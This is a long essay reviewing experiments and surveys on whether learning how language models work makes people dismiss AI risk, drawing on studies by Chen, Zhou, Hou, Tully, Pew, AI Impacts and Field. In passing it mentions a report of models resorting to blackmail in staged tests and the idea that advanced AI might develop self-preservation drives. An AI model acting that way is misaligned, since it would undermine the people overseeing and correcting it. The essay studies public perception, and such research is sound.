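Many people already doubted the intelligence of language models before the best-known videos on how they work came out. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (July 2023), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found people questioning whether GPT-4 had real intelligence, although opinion of AI was positive overall. It was published more than a year before Sanderson's short video and Karpathy's three-hour one, so those two videos can't have started the doubts. Other explainers were already available and may have contributed to them.

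Newspapers may be one source of this scepticism. In The Argument, Piper calls their descriptions of AI as guessing words "highbrow misinformation". She borrows the term from Joseph Heath, who used it for misleading claims about climate change in respectable publications. He noticed that articles often included the accurate version deep in the text, but their framing led most readers to misunderstand it.

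In Popular Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic*, the MIT researcher Yoon Kim explains that predicting the most likely response sounds simple but takes "incredibly sophisticated knowledge" of language and the world. People who saw only the headline would have learned roughly the opposite. Someone who has read headlines like this for three years may take Sanderson's definition as further confirmation that chatbots are basic, even though he never wrote "basic" or "just".

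Lin traces such slogans to researchers and critics as well as journalists. Some began as careful comparisons. The phrase "a blurry JPEG" of the web, for example, compared a language model to a compressed image that keeps the gist but loses detail. People then repeated it as if it described everything a model could do. But Lin also cites research showing that, since ChatGPT's release, news coverage has focused more on danger and described AI more often in human terms. So newspapers have been giving readers reasons to fear AI as well as to dismiss it, and it isn't obvious which has had more effect.

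News can also change viewers' mood much faster than a lesson could. In Mahmoud's collection, the share of negative comments rose from 43 percent in January 2023 to 73 percent in March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. A change in which videos people were commenting on might also explain the jump.

### Distrust of the companies

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because of who gives them. *Ask Me Anything!* (Bareis, 2026) examines company websites, New York Times articles, and blog posts and interviews by prominent people in Silicon Valley. It includes talk of an apocalypse among the things that built up the hype around chatbots, alongside the spectacle of technology giants battling each other and an almost religious sense of mission. A person who sees the warnings this way can think, without knowing how language models work, that a company gains from making its product sound powerful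 enough to end the world.

Some viewers who seem unmoved by AI risk after a video on how language models work may be reacting to this suspicion rather than to the video's explanation. The suspicion doesn't refute the warnings, because a company can have a commercial reason to exaggerate a real danger, and many people with nothing to sell are also worried.

The reader who objected to Piper's column in The Argument complained about marketing and missing results. They wrote that for three years their inbox had filled every day with people announcing what a big deal AI was, and that it sometimes felt like a coordinated propaganda campaign. They also asked where the flood of software was if AI was so good at writing it. A video that changed this reader's mind about next-token prediction would not address either complaint.

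The blogger who disliked Sanderson's definition had similar grievances. In the same post, the blogger predicts that trillions of dollars will be spent on AI for a very poor return. The post ends with an attack on Microsoft's quantum computing and everything the company has made since Windows 7, and that low opinion of Microsoft didn't come from learning how language models work.

### Bad experiences, and work

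People also doubt AI because they have seen it make mistakes, and for many that experience is old. One commenter in the Mahmoud collection wondered whether people would stop using ChatGPT once they realised that it was always hallucinating, or inventing things. The comments in that collection end in early 2024, and anyone who formed an opinion then and has rarely used a chatbot since is judging models that companies have replaced several times. A video about how models work won't necessarily correct that outdated impression. Sanderson's 2024 lesson takes its numbers from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the loop it shows would look much the same for a current model.

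Experience at work may have the opposite effect. In The Argument, Piper says her impression is that this experience matters more than anything else. Most of the socialists she knows of are convinced that AI is meaningless hype, except those with data-analysis jobs. She describes journalists and sociologists as mostly scornful. Programmers, economists and analysts are mostly amazed, she writes, because they have seen AI do things they knew were hard.

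Piper thinks the journalists are sceptical because they are unusually good at writing, and AI isn't yet as good at it as some of them are. They judge the technology by the task on which it impresses them least. Karpathy similarly thinks that people who ask small questions never see what a model can do with a hard one. Both explanations are weak because each rests on what one person has noticed. People who already admire AI may also choose jobs or projects where they can use it, so their enthusiasm could come before their experience with it. The objecting reader thought writers were the people most likely to be awed by language models, and had been unimpressed after using Claude for programming. That experience is a small problem for Piper's theory, but she is describing tendencies, which one unimpressed programmer doesn't refute.

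If she is right, an office worker who uses an agent every day and a novelist who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 could leave opposite comments under the same video lesson for reasons that have little to do with it.

### How people build their own theories

Many people never look for a technical explanation but still have ideas about how chatbots work. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus-group discussions among laypeople and found that they built such theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect from it, and they shaped how people used it.

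Technical terms can easily mislead people who don't know what they mean. "Machine learning" might suggest that a chatbot learns from each conversation, when its weights stay fixed while people talk to it. A video explaining how language models work could correct that mistake. It could also give viewers a comparison, such as phone autocomplete, that they may remember long after they have forgotten technical details like softmax.

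Focus groups are good for finding out which theories people hold, but they are too small to show how common each one is. Li and colleagues also studied how people understand and use chatbots, which is a separate question from whether they fear a catastrophe.

People with the least technical vocabulary may have the most room to change their minds. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, describes people in the United States and India who lacked clear words for how chatbots produce language and used human ones like "thinking". A video about tokens would give them the word "predicting" instead. That could change their picture of AI much more than that of someone who already thought it was nothing but math, but these viewers probably don't comment on Hackaday.

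## What happens in experiments when people are shown how a model works?

Researchers can test whether an explanation changes people's minds by choosing at random who sees it and then asking everybody the same questions. Random assignment spreads people with different views fairly evenly across the groups, so a clear difference in the groups' answers probably comes from what they saw. The experiments closest to this question use short videos, cards or articles rather than Sanderson's or Karpathy's lessons.

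### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who had no programming experience and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to one of the videos or to no video, with about 117 people in each group.

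The videos share an introduction, a narrator and a passage about how models learn from enormous amounts of text. They present the model in different ways, based on Dennett's three stances. The tool video gives advice on using a chatbot, such as asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just asking about Paris. The companion video compares talking to a model to talking to a close friend, and ends by calling models "social and intelligent beings".

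The machine video resembles a very short mechanics video. The narrator says that models "simply predict what word comes next", add that word to the text and start again. The video then explains that attention picks up clues from the context. In the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", "favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down the likely places. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the most likely, such as "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains".

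The script leaves out matrices, post-training, and the trouble researchers have explaining why a model makes its predictions. Viewers therefore heard something like Sanderson's definition without his caveat, so if a five-minute lesson can make people think of a model as a mere machine, this one had a good chance of doing it. The script isn't entirely deflating, though, because the narrator also says that models are transforming society and that people should know how they work to use them safely.

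Afterwards, everyone rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including doing computations, remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups together. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five abilities mentioned in the companion video.

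The machine video did not make people attribute less of a mind to the models. The averages that Chen and colleagues report work out to about 2.39 for the machine and tool groups combined, compared with 2.44 for people who watched no video. The dismissal claim first requires that a lesson change what viewers think a model is, and this experiment did not show that change.

These people may already have thought of models as machines. They gave average ratings of 1.75 for emotional abilities and 1.12 for bodily ones, such as feeling tired, so a video could hardly lower them. But this can't fully explain the result, because the average for cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, was 4.60. Someone who reacted like Weizenbaum's observer would have lowered those ratings after learning that the model predicts one word at a time, and the researchers found no sign that people did.

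Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, at 4.95 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.47 for those who watched nothing. This could be the false sense of understanding, since most of them gave much the same ratings as people who had seen no video. But they had also learned something about the subject, which is a fair reason to be a little more confident. The questions have no agreed right answers, so the researchers couldn't check whether the extra confidence was justified.

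The finding that best fits the dismissal claim is that people who had watched the machine video felt more positive about language models overall than people who had watched nothing (an average of 4.98 compared with 4.48, on a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). Slovic's work on dread suggests that people fear a hazard more when they think nobody can control it, so feeling able to control a chatbot might make AI in general seem less frightening.

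But someone can be fond of ChatGPT and still fear what its successors will do. The statistical evidence is also thin. Chen and colleagues asked five questions of this kind and found differences between the groups on four. Of those four, the evidence was weakest for the question about feelings, with a p-value of .030. If the videos had made no difference, a gap at least that big would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time. They didn't report asking the question about feelings again in their second study.

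### Catching a contradiction

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to some of a new set of 604 people, with 150 to 152 in each group. This time they also tested how people would use a model's answers. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one contradictory reply, Theta answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned that diving there is completely banned.

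People gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time in every group, so watching the machine video didn't make them rely on Theta less overall. It did make them rely on Theta less when its replies contradicted themselves. People in the machine group agreed with 57 percent of the contradictory replies, compared with 62 percent across all four groups. They agreed with 87 percent of the consistent replies, compared with 85 percent across all four groups.

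People who had just heard how next-word prediction works were quicker to reject a paragraph that was inconsistent. This was sensible, because nothing in next-word prediction checks whether the end of a paragraph agrees with the beginning. But they accepted consistent replies as readily as other participants did, and a consistent reply can be completely wrong. Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people would know the answers to, and participants agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

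A few minutes with Theta also lowered some people's opinion of language models. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who used Theta before rating the models' cognitive abilities gave an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't used it yet. In the tool group, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33. This fits Piper's and Karpathy's view that people judge AI by what it has done for them. But Theta contradicted itself half the time, far more often than a real chatbot does, so participants had an unusually bad experience.

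People's ratings of the models on the five cognitive abilities in both surveys also fell, from 5.58 in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025, even though the models had improved. The researchers suggest this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. They also recruited people differently in 2025, asking about their use of AI instead of their knowledge of it, which might account for some of the drop.

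### How small an effect could the researchers have missed?

When researchers find no difference between two groups, the lesson may have had no effect or one too small to detect. Researchers often measure effects with d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. They usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

Suppose there are *n* people in each group. Even if a lesson does nothing, the two averages will differ a little by chance, typically by about √(2/*n*) in units of d. Researchers normally count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times as big as that, because chance alone would exceed this line only 5 percent of the time. A true effect that sits exactly on the line would cross it in only half of all experiments. To cross it in 80 percent of them, which is the usual standard, the effect has to be another 0.84 units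 bigger, or 2.80 in total:

smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) = √(15.7/*n*)

A study with 117 people per group can reliably detect an effect of 0.37 or larger, and one with 150 per group can detect 0.32 or larger. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group. Chen and colleagues planned their first study around a fairly large effect of 0.5.

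The machine video might therefore have slightly lowered people's opinion of models' minds. Given the reported margins of error, the true scores of the machine and tool groups could be anywhere from about a quarter of a point below the no-video group's to about an eighth of a point above. The results do rule out that a five-minute lesson makes people see ChatGPT as little more than a calculator.

Small effects matter when a video has millions of viewers. If a lesson lowered worry by 0.2 standard deviations, and worry follows a bell curve, the share of viewers more worried than the typical person was before the lesson would fall from 50 to about 42 percent. That is almost 80,000 people per million. Nobody would notice this from comments, and an experiment the size of Chen and colleagues' would usually miss it.

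By the same calculation, a proper test of Sanderson's lesson would need a large sample. Researchers could compare his short video with a version that leaves out his twenty seconds on how hard it is to explain a model's predictions. The two versions would probably differ by less than 0.2 in their effect. Detecting an effect half as big takes four times as many people, so finding a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per version.

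### Adding the mechanism to a warning

Chatbots usually come with a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better, and whether it helps to explain why the mistakes happen. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the disclaimer, and the other four read a series of cards about risks.

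Each risk card named a risk, explained it briefly, and gave an example conversation about health with a note on what was wrong with it. In one, someone writes that they and their partner are thinking about starting a family, and the reply assumes that the partner is a husband. Two of the four groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. In each pair, one group first read cards about how models work, which explained, for instance, that a model generates text according to probabilities and that its answers are hard to trace to a source.

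Everybody then went through the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as pre-diabetes, loneliness and knee pain, and rated 11 statements about trusting AI with their health on a 5-point scale. The average rating was 3.13 among people who had seen only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who had read any of the risk cards (d = 0.45). The cards about health lowered trust somewhat more than the general ones.

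The mechanism cards had a smaller and less certain effect, lowering trust by a further 0.21, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.41. The p-value was .071, just above the usual threshold of .05, though a second test run as a check gave .046. The margin of error excludes zero even though the first p-value is above .05 because the researchers calculated the two in different ways. Zhou and colleagues count their prediction about the mechanism as unsupported, but suggest there may be a small effect worth testing on more people.

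That view is reasonable. The experiment compared about 190 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.29. If the true effect were 0.21, an experiment of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from understanding the mechanism. The groups that read the mechanism cards read more cards in total, all about things that go wrong, so a longer warning might have had the same effect. Zhou and colleagues also had no group that read only about the mechanism, so we can't tell from this experiment how trust changes in viewers of Sanderson's video, who learn how a model works without also reading a list of its failures.

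One participant commented that the mechanism cards explained "a lot about the kinds of results I have gotten". Others said the cards didn't match what they had seen, pointing out that a chatbot does sometimes give its sources. Karpathy's viewers could react the same way, since a lesson that describes a model working alone will seem out of date to someone whose chatbot searches the web.

The cards didn't help people decide when to rely on a model. Average confidence in that decision was 3.85 among people who had read risk cards and 3.97 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The mechanism cards made no clear difference to confidence either. Many people concluded that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how.

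The result depended partly on what people already knew. Zhou and colleagues had given everyone a two-question quiz, and one question tested whether they knew that a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, the lowest scorers trusted AI most and were the surest about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of the high scorers, but only the high scorers became more confident about when to rely on AI. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and most of the other combinations the researchers tried showed nothing, so the findings should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

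### Less trust, and more worry or less

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they were worried about catastrophic risk. Their questions about minds, feelings, trust and reliance are not good substitutes.

Lower trust in a model's answers could easily make someone less worried about catastrophe. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants wrote that the unreliability of language models "seems to make it useless", unless people find a structured way of using them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is useless for questions about knee pain is unlikely to worry that it will take over the world.

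But lower trust could also make somebody more worried. Another participant pointed out that nobody had decided who is liable when AI is wrong. Someone who thinks this way may see unreliable systems spreading through hospitals and armies with nobody in charge of them, and worry more with each new example of a bad answer. Both participants could have given a 2 to the statement that they can always rely on AI in a tough health situation.

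People can also trust AI with one job and not another. After reading the risk cards, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions but still preferred a chatbot for company when they were lonely. If a person's trust varies this much between two uses of the same program, we can't infer from an average trust score what they think about a future system that can run a company or design a virus.

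*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has the same gap. Researchers randomly showed some people a general warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. In one study, another group also learned the chatbot's motives. The researchers measured people's opinions on the issues the chatbot argued about and their general trust in AI, but these measures don't show whether the warning changed how people saw AI risk. Someone who resisted the chatbot might be alarmed that it tried to persuade them, or reassured that it failed.

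### After an explainer, do people expect to lose control?

Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) came closer to measuring the fear itself. It tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans without a computer science background read seven or eight pages and gave their views on AI before and afterwards. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the ones that suggest films on Netflix, in a version with or without human-like wording.

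The pages on language models came from an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, an article in MIT Technology Review and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Readers learned how the models work, but also that nobody fully understands them and that they were getting better at difficult science problems. The dismissal claim is about learning how the models work, and the opacity claim is about learning that nobody fully understands them. The experiment can't separate the two, but it can show what happens when people get all of this information together.

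Before reading, people rated three statements about losing control, including that more advanced AI systems may become harder to override. Average agreement was around 3.2 in each group. After reading, they rated three different statements: that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, that future systems may harm people who can't stop them, and that people may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement fell in every group, but this may only mean that the new statements were harder to agree with, since one of the earlier statements was that AI can influence people's opinions, which few people would deny.

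The useful comparison is between the groups after reading, since they all rated the same statements. People who had read about language models averaged about 2.85, and people who had read about recommendation systems averaged about 2.47. One point is one step between answers, such as from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". Hou and colleagues designed the study to compare wordings and didn't test this gap, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. With more than 330 people on each side, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time, even if answers had varied as widely as the scale allows.

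People who had just read how language models work were more inclined to expect a loss of control than people who had read about film recommendations, which is some evidence against the dismissal claim. But one of the three statements nearly summarizes the MIT Technology Review article, so readers could agree with it because they remembered the article, without feeling more worried. For this to explain the whole gap, the two groups would have to differ by more than a full step on that statement alone, which is a large difference but a possible one.

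The experiment also had no group that read nothing. Reading about Netflix might have made AI seem less threatening, in which case the pages on language models may not have worried anyone. The announcement of o1-preview might have had more effect than the material on how models work or on what remains mysterious about them, because it described what the model could do.

The results for wording were clearer. One version of the article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured the wording having no real effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

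If small changes in wording have so little effect, viewers might respond similarly to Sanderson's "sophisticated mathematical function" and the unofficial retelling's "just a mathematical function". But Hou and colleagues didn't test words like "just" or "autocomplete", which belittle the model as well as making it sound less human.

Chen and colleagues' companion video did change people's views, but it claimed that a model truly cares about the person talking to it, which goes much further than choosing different verbs. Hou and colleagues also conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

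### Warnings about catastrophe

In the same experiment, 97 people read a packet about the dangers of AI, which the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning about AI, and Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail in staged tests.

These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The researchers calculated that the data were more than 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed opinions than if it hadn't. The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain some of that drop.

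People who had just read about catastrophe averaged 3.07 on the later statements about losing control, while people who had read the ordinary explainer of language models averaged 2.85. That gap is smaller than the one between the explainer's readers and people who had read about recommendations. If the explainer had mainly taught people that AI is harmless, its readers should have ended up much further from those who had read about catastrophe.

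*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies develop it largely unhindered.

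The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the size of that increase is partly an effect of how the survey worked. People chose a range, such as 40 to 60 percent or 60 to 80 percent, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range. Moving up one range therefore raised the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

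Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who go to a lecture with that title are hardly typical. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker after listening to him for an hour. But the changes in their answers varied with how much they already knew. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

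The audience for the extinction talk also became more confident in their estimates, just as Chen and colleagues' viewers became more confident in their ratings of models' minds after a lesson about next-word prediction.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have responded to one of Kestin's questions. He had asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because learning from human writing may make them better at interpreting what people want. Two people are far too few to show that this happened. But the argument uses a fact about how the models work as a reason to worry less, and a person can accept it without thinking the models are stupid. A viewer who learns from Sanderson that a model's abilities come from predicting human text could reach the same conclusion. If a survey then found this viewer less worried, researchers couldn't tell from that result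 whether the viewer had dismissed the danger or thought about it carefully.

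## Do people who know more about AI worry less about it?

The experiments gave people a few minutes of information and questioned them right afterwards. Surveys can reach people who have been learning about AI for years, though they can't show what a video does to its viewers. If learning how AI works makes people dismiss its dangers, people who know a lot about it should on average worry less than people who know little. Whether surveys find this depends on how the researchers define knowledge and worry.

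### Who wants to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Of 301 people they asked online, 64 percent expected those who knew more to be keener to use it. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more.

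The researchers measured knowledge of AI, which they call AI literacy, mostly with multiple-choice tests. One has 25 questions covering how AI works, where companies use it, how to use it well and what the law requires, so a high score doesn't mean that someone could explain softmax. For a second test, they had chatbots write the questions from a list of 17 skills taken from earlier research.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took the longer test and read an example of ChatGPT's writing. They then rated how they would use such a program for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice and a report on the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, on a scale from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). On average, ratings were half a point lower for every ten additional questions a student answered correctly on the test. About 42 percent of the students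 failed an attention check, but the link remained when the researchers left them out.

The pattern was similar among 1,006 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They said whether they would prefer a human or AI to do jobs such as creating a recipe or making up a funny story. Each extra correct answer went with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI on a 7-point scale.

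A comparison of 27 countries found a similar pattern. When one country's AI talent score was twice another's, about 6 percentage points fewer of its people agreed with statements such as that AI products make life easier. The gap shrank to less than 4 points after the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy. But the talent score is based on things like job titles and online courses, and a country can have many AI engineers without the average person there knowing much about AI.

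Tully and colleagues think people who don't know how AI works are more likely to see it as magic, and that this makes them want to use it. In the study of 1,006 Americans, low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". This is close to Weizenbaum's prediction that an observer stops finding a program magical after learning how it works. But the researchers estimate that seeing AI as magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 points per question, so most of the link has some other explanation.

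Knowing more about AI also didn't put people off it in general. In the last study, low scorers were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as telling jokes, but high scorers were keener on it for tasks that don't, such as analysing data.

### Wanting AI and fearing it

Willingness to use AI is a different measure from worry about it, as is the trust that Zhou and colleagues measured in their experiment. A person can use ChatGPT all day and still be frightened of future AI, or refuse to let it write their wedding speech and still think talk of extinction is nonsense.

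Tully and colleagues measured fear of AI in one study, mainly to rule it out as an explanation. They gave the 17-question test to 1,000 people online and asked how much they feared that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against us, make us obsolete, or leave us unable to connect with each other. People with lower scores were slightly more willing to use AI and also more afraid of it. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a 7-point scale.

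This supports the dismissal claim, because it links tested knowledge to less fear of something close to catastrophe. But the link is weak. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.11, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one, so test scores account for a little over 1 percent of the variation in fear. The average also combines a fear that AI will turn on people with a fear that people will grow apart, and the second isn't a catastrophic risk.

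The same people also rated whether AI could do things such as compose a song, write a news article or pilot a plane. On average, high scorers were less afraid of AI but thought it was more capable, so a low opinion of the technology probably doesn't explain why they were less afraid.

Low scorers saw AI as more magical but less capable. The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), raises the possibility that emphasising AI's magic in marketing could make customers overestimate it.

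### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more positive about AI than the general public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024. One covered 5,410 US adults in August, and the other covered 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts lived in the US and had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. In these surveys, 51 percent of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

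The experts differed from the public more on some dangers than on others, however. They were much less likely to be very worried about job losses (25 percent, against 56 percent of the public) and about people losing their connection with one another (37 against 57). But despite their enthusiasm for AI, they were as likely as the public to be very worried about bias in its decisions (55 percent of each group) and slightly more likely to be very worried about people getting inaccurate information from it (70 against 66).

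Pew didn't include extinction or loss of control in this comparison, so the 15 percent can't tell us how many experts dismiss catastrophic risk.

The experts also thought AI was more capable. About half thought today's AI would drive better than professional drivers, compared with 19 percent of the public. Like Tully and colleagues' high scorers, they thought more highly of AI and worried less about it.

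Three-quarters of the experts also expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Among the experts, 53 percent of men were more excited than concerned, compared with 30 percent of women. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. It seems unlikely that these two groups differ mainly in how well they understand how AI works.

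### Researchers on the worst outcomes

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveys researchers about extinction. Its *FAQ* lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest took place in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

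The main question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed understand the mechanics far better than someone who has watched a seven-minute video, and about half of them still think there is at least a one in ten chance of the worst outcomes. So understanding the mechanics isn't enough to make people dismiss the danger. But AI Impacts didn't ask the public the same question, so its survey can't show whether researchers worry more or less than other people. Researchers who worry may also have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, Portfolio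 notes that the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Because their answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years, their estimates of extinction risk are probably not very precise either.

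Half of AI Impacts' researchers see a serious chance of disaster, while only 15 percent of the experts Pew surveyed a few months earlier were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The surveys asked different questions as well as polling different groups. A researcher who loves using AI at work and puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could truthfully tell Pew that they were more excited than concerned.

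Some people who study the inner workings of models also worry about AI. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, describes a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of the largest AI laboratories. Nanda, whose team tries to find out what models compute, put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. The series' makers admit that their sample isn't representative. They found people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

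Other surveys report higher numbers partly because they count smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave 70 percent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them each a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe in that survey could be a million deaths, or a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths.

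Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### Knowing the machine and knowing the arguments

An engineer can know every step a language model takes to turn tokens into probabilities without having read an argument for why AI might be dangerous. A viewer who has watched only Sanderson is in a similar position, with much less technical detail. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure technical knowledge and familiarity with the risk arguments separately. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

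Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning, such as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and four from AI safety. The safety ideas included instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.

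Everybody knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had done no more than hear of it. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a mistake.)

Among the 111 people in Field's study, those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences in opinion, although Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated" with less concern. With a sample this size, the true correlation could be between about −0.05 and −0.40.

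The gap looks larger for particular beliefs. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AI if it behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15 percent is about four people.

A bigger problem is the safety researchers, who numbered only about ten and mostly came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary from their job, and many presumably took the job because they were already worried. On a 5-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. With a gap that wide, ten people could account for much of the correlation in the whole sample.

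Field also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. This fits the claim that explaining how language models work leads viewers to dismiss AI risk, but part of the difference may come from the safety researchers, who were less familiar with the harder machine learning ideas.

Knowing a term isn't quite the same as knowing the argument behind it. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the phrase well. Those who agreed without knowing the phrase could have worked the idea out for themselves or picked it up from a film.

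Even experts' answers are hard to reduce to a single level of worry. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may have meant that the risks are real but exaggerated.

One participant, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This participant was an expert, and the answer is close to the argument that dismisses AI risk because language models only predict the next token. Another participant thought the biggest misconception was that the people giving the warnings are talking only about language models. That answer counters the dismissive argument, because how today's language models work is weak evidence about a different kind of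 system.

Field then tested directly whether reading about safety changes experts' minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why controlling AI might be hard, and another was a Wired article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and participants reacted similarly to very different passages.

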